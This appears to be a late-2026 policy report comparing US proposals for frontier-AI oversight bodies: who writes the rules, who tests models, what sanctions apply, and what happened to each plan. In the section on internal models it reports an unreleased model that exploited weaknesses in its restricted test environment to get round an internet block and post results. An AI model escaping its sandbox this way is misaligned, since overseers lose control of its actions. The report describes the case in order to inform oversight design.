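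Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) objects that this could make a justified delay look like a threat to American competitiveness. He proposes giving public-interest members a majority on the board and publishing summaries of the audits.

In July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a Standards Body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of its funding. The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models. It might update its tests every three months, and would eventually keep some of them secret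 so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

Developers would begin by voluntarily sharing models for review "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this would let a developer share a model only two days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Exclusion from the US market is a much stronger sanction than anything in Google's paper. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

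Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third plan, which White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing in July. According to Claims Journal, the plan would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It was still unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it and how the SEC would oversee AI companies.

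### Thomas's design

Thomas works out many of the details that these plans leave open. His proposed body would cover any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer). Only a handful of models on the market exceed that threshold. Thomas would eventually replace it with a test of capability, because the threshold measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do.

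The supervisor would set the threshold, since existing members might otherwise choose one that suited them. The supervisor could also designate a company that had clearly organized its business to avoid the rules. Under Hassabis's plan, by contrast, the Standards Body would decide which models it covered.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, although each founding company might have its own seat at first. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

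The body's technical staff would draft rules for the board and supervisor to approve. The supervisor could also ask for a rule on a given subject by a statutory deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. The power grid's federal supervisor cannot impose its own rules, so it could not have written a winter standard after the 2011 freeze.

Thomas worries that a politicised supervisor could abuse this reserve power. The supervisor would have to stay within the subjects Congress had listed, invite public comment on its requests and give reasons for its own rules, and a developer could challenge it in court. These safeguards would slow the supervisor down, but the delay would matter less if the threat of a government rule led the industry to write a good one first.

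Separate enforcement staff would audit developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring released models. If a company contested a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on how to fix the problem. Formal hearings would be rare, and companies could appeal the decisions to the board, the supervisor and then a federal court. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions.

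Developers would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to approve safety tests. The power to revoke that licence could give the body a sanction well short of blocking a model, much as FINRA can bar a broker without closing the firm. But the body would have to avoid punishing safety officers for decisions that a chief executive had forced on them.

A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers, including foreign developers that use American data centres. For example, a levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of computing would raise $200 million a year. Thomas thinks the levy would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget, but it would do so only partly, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop AI.

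### Anthropic's bill and court-ordered halts

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed a system run by a government agency. It would cover developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Independent evaluators would examine the models and publish reviews of the developers' own risk reports.

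The framework gives several options for stopping a dangerous model. Under one, the agency could forbid new releases if a required evaluation was missing or the evaluator had too little access. These breaches would be fairly easy to prove, because the agency would not have to show that the model was about to cause a disaster.

The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress has a narrower trigger. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

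Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but no other agency could suspend it. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

This would protect developers from improvised orders like those issued in June, but the evidence would have to be unusually clear. A judge might have to decide whether a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss was enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

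### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI a permanent institution with its own legal powers and funding. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to go ahead.

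A developer could also release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. If CAISI had 30 days for each evaluation but could finish only two a month, and five developers submitted models at once, three of the models could be released unevaluated.

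The deadline protects developers from an agency that delays a product through incompetence or spite. Publishing a bad result would put pressure on a developer even if CAISI could not stop the release. OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that nobody had evaluated, so a developer that wanted government contracts would have more reason to cooperate than one that sold only to the public.

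### Standards set by government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give industry much less control. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let developers advise on safety standards, but a federal regulator would write them. A developer's published framework would have to meet those standards, and new versions could not protect the public less than earlier ones.

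Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If enough competent private verifiers emerged, each developer would face two examinations for each type of risk, one by the government and one by a verifier that the developer chose. In a final phase, the government could assign a second private verifier to replace its own examiners. It would still do some examinations in every area so that its staff kept their skills.

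Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator managed, and no verifier could depend too heavily on one customer. The verifiers could not write rules or impose penalties. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or recall a model for 72 hours, and would then have to ask a court for more time.

ARI would cover developers that had begun training a model of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI's and Anthropic's financial tests would both exclude a start-up that had little revenue and spent $60 million on such a model. Thomas would include it so that start-ups had a vote on the rules.

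Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department test, before release, any model that exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face steep daily fines for violations.

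### Competing private regulators

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a market of private regulators in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

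Competition could encourage private regulators to find cheaper and better tests, and a developer that disliked one regulator could try another. But it could reward lenient regulators. Suppose certification saves a developer $50 million in legal risk, and meeting a strict regulator's demands costs $40 million while meeting a lenient one's costs $5 million. The developer gains $10 million with the strict regulator and $45 million with the lenient one, so it chooses the lenient one unless the government has revoked that regulator's licence.

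California considered a similar system in SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. The bill stalled in the state Senate's appropriations committee, and California instead passed SB 53, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that across the states, the strictest AI bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

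### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who must join | Who tests | Who decides disputes | Sanction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Each developer at first, later the FARO | Frontier developers | Developers, with outside auditors | Not specified | Not specified | Industry |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Not specified | Eventually, no US release | Mostly industry |
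| Bessent-backed plan | AI and financial firms would help | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thomas | The body, or the supervisor if it fails to act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | The body's staff | The board, the supervisor, then the courts | Extra tests, monitoring, fines, suspension | Computing providers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, with developers writing their own safety plans | The largest developers | Developers and registered evaluators | A federal judge | Court-ordered halt for extreme risks | Developers may pay evaluators |
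| OpenAI | Congress, with standards from CAISI | Developers of the most capable models | CAISI and certified assessors | Not specified | Consequences for broken duties, but CAISI cannot block a release | Taxpayers fund CAISI, developers hire auditors |
| ARI | A federal regulator | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Government, perhaps later private verifiers | The regulator, with courts reviewing emergency orders | Penalties, halts and recalls | Government, with developers paying verifiers |
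| Ball's private regulators | Competing licensed bodies | Nobody | The body the developer chooses | The body, or courts in lawsuits | Loss of certification and legal protection | Developers |

Only Thomas's design gives an industry body its own rules, inspectors and sanctions from the start. Anthropic's and ARI's proposals leave the strongest sanctions to government and use private organisations mainly to gather evidence.

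### When a voluntary phase ends

Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that. The Standards Body would also keep replacing its tests, so a developer could always argue that the latest ones needed more time. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory.

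The argument for waiting to give an AI body binding powers has some merit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A compulsory test that missed dangerous models and failed safe ones would do harm. But the power grid's reliability standards stayed voluntary for nearly four decades and became compulsory only after a huge blackout.

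Congress could instead set the date in advance. The tests might become compulsory after 18 months unless the supervisor published reasons for a single six-month delay. Developers could still dispute the quality of the tests, but they could no longer delay the requirement indefinitely by doing so.

OpenAI's plan has a similar weakness, because CAISI's evaluations would become compulsory only after CAISI had enough staff. Congress could avoid the requirement by underfunding CAISI. ARI's phased plan is safer because the government would examine developers from the start, and only the use of private verifiers would come later.

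### Rivals on the board

Thomas expects competition to help enforcement. Each rule would cost some developers more than others, so at least one company should always want the body to enforce it. For example, if an extra security check cost one developer $5 million and its rival $50 million, the first would have good reason to complain if its rival skipped it.

Competition between members may not be enough to make them police one another. Nasdaq dealers in the early 1990s competed for customers but shared an interest in wide spreads, and AI developers could likewise all prefer a weak rule on delaying releases. With only a handful of members, a company might also avoid reporting a rival because it expects to be reported in return.

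Thomas's proposed independent majority is a sensible protection, but the industry governors could still weaken it. On a board with seven independent governors and five from industry, for example, three of the industry governors could block any new independent candidate. If they blocked replacements for three vacant independent seats, industry would have a majority of five to four. Staggered terms make that less likely, and Congress could prevent it by letting independent governors stay until their successors took office.

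The board would also hear companies' appeals, so governors elected by a developer's competitors could help decide that developer's case. The NASD's 1996 settlement took control of prosecutions away from committees of its members. An AI body would similarly need to keep governors with a conflict of interest out of individual cases, even if they could vote on general rules.

Independent governors may not be enough if companies control the money. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded AI evaluation to credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. It proposes using only non-industry money to decide what counts as safe, while letting developers fund shared testing equipment. This would reduce developers' influence over the most important decisions, but the standards would depend on continued funding from Congress or philanthropists.

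### Foreign and open-weight models

A rule that covered only American developers would put them at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to foreign models. The problem became more urgent in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed.

Thomas would not let foreign developers vote on the rules, but would bar American cloud companies and other distributors from offering a foreign closed model until the body had certified it. The body could enforce this rule against an American cloud company even if a Chinese developer ignored the body.

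This works less well for open-weight models, because there may be no company between the download and the user. Thomas proposes a government registry of models that have passed publicly funded tests. A business could deploy only a registered model and would have to confirm that it had not weakened the safeguards. Confirming this might be difficult for a hospital that had retrained a model on its own records, since even well-meant retraining can change a model's behaviour.

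No registry would stop a determined person from running an unregistered model at home. Thomas accepts this because he thinks businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That is reasonable for workplace software but less reassuring for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a few private users could do most of the harm.

In the long term, Google proposes that countries recognise each other's tests, which would save developers from repeating them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, however, allies would probably be reluctant to accept a standard from an industry-funded American body. Kahn notes that a country could still build a dangerous model for its own military, with no need to sell it in the United States.

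### Models used inside a company

A test before public release can come too late. In July, Kahn reports, OpenAI described an unreleased model it had been using internally. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post an experiment's results, one of which was to use GitHub, a code-sharing website. Its restricted test environment blocked internet access, so it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses there and posted the results anyway. OpenAI paused the model's use and developed new safeguards.

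Hassabis's plan might not have required a test before that happened, because its 30-day review is tied to release. OpenAI's own plan would also apply its main evaluation only before public release, though outside assessors would periodically examine powerful internal models. Anthropic proposes that developers' risk reports cover internal models substantially riskier than their public ones.

Thomas and ARI go further. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety tests before use, and ARI counts internal use as deployment. ARI would also require developers to report every three months on how much of their research AI had taken over, and to report any major change within four business days. The regulator could learn from these reports that a company was relying on a powerful new model before releasing it as a product.

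Deciding when internal use begins would be harder. Researchers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe, and they may do so many times during training. One rule could allow early experiments on isolated computers but require an examination before the model uses the internet or does the company's ordinary research. The company would need to record this access, because outsiders would seldom see a breach.

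### A supervisor without engineers

The SEC has long experience with self-regulatory bodies, but Thomas doubts that it has the technical expertise or security clearances to judge models' cyber and biological risks, so he prefers CAISI. However, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic.

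That decision points to a serious difficulty, because the people best able to check a frontier developer have often worked for one. Hiring them creates conflicts of interest, but without them the supervisor may be unable to understand the evidence. Barring them from judging a recent employer would be better than excluding them completely.

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 100 engineers would cost $100 million, less than a tenth of FINRA's budget. He thinks Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same hiring freedom and industry funding as a private body, but probably would not. ARI suggests using the special pay rules of a national laboratory, which would help the government hire experts without making industry the regulator.

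Thomas's design would work badly under a weak supervisor. The supervisor is supposed to make the industry body act by threatening to write a rule itself, but that threat has little credibility if the supervisor has no staff who could write one. Anthropic's bill would need fewer government engineers because registered evaluators would collect much of the evidence, but it would still need officials who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one and explain the danger to a judge.

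ARI's first phase would need the most government staff. But Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be quicker and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors. Her argument is persuasive for a market that small.

### What became of the plans

None of these proposals had become federal law by early December 2026. The Trump administration had repeatedly ruled out compulsory licensing, and its June order said that the voluntary review did not authorise any. In July its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). In September, MeriTalk's *Cairncross* quoted the National Cyber Director as opposing a "top-down regulatory regime".

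The government had nevertheless restricted models in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions together amounted to a licensing system. Developers could not be sure what the system required. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. In this report's terms, the government had real authority over some releases but denied that it had created a formal power to control them.

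That autumn, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk persuaded Trump to stall one of the plans for an industry-funded regulator, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The newspaper does not name the plan, but its description fits the one Bessent had helped develop. Musk had called Hassabis's proposal a "thoughtful framework" in July, so his praise for the general idea evidently did not extend to every version.

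The companies of all three men signed the White House accord on 29 September, which avoided creating a new regulator. The separate standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to launch in early 2027 could develop useful tests. But the reported plan has no government supervisor, so it resembles the voluntary phase of Hassabis's proposal without the promise of a compulsory phase.

The administration has looked instead to existing law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC opened an investigation into several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that the new AI task force was considering how to apply liability laws. These efforts could lead to penalties after harm or deception, but they do not create a general duty to pass a safety test before release.

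In Congress, Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It was one of several competing proposals, including the FRONTIER Act. Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, citing the Associated Press, reported that before the election Democrats were pressing for a firmer response to AI, while the Republican Speaker of the House largely deferred to the White House.

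Voters elected a new Congress in November, and it begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be introduced again. Trump, who is in office until January 2029, can veto any bill that reaches him, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. An AI body with binding powers therefore probably needs his support, or a crisis serious enough that many Republicans would vote to override him.

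States may be able to create some of the same powers sooner. Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz. OpenAI's plan would override state laws that cover the same frontier risks, and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. Khan warns against overriding state laws before the federal system works. If Congress cancelled the state rules in 2027 but CAISI could not test models properly until 2029, developers would have fewer binding duties for two years than they have now.
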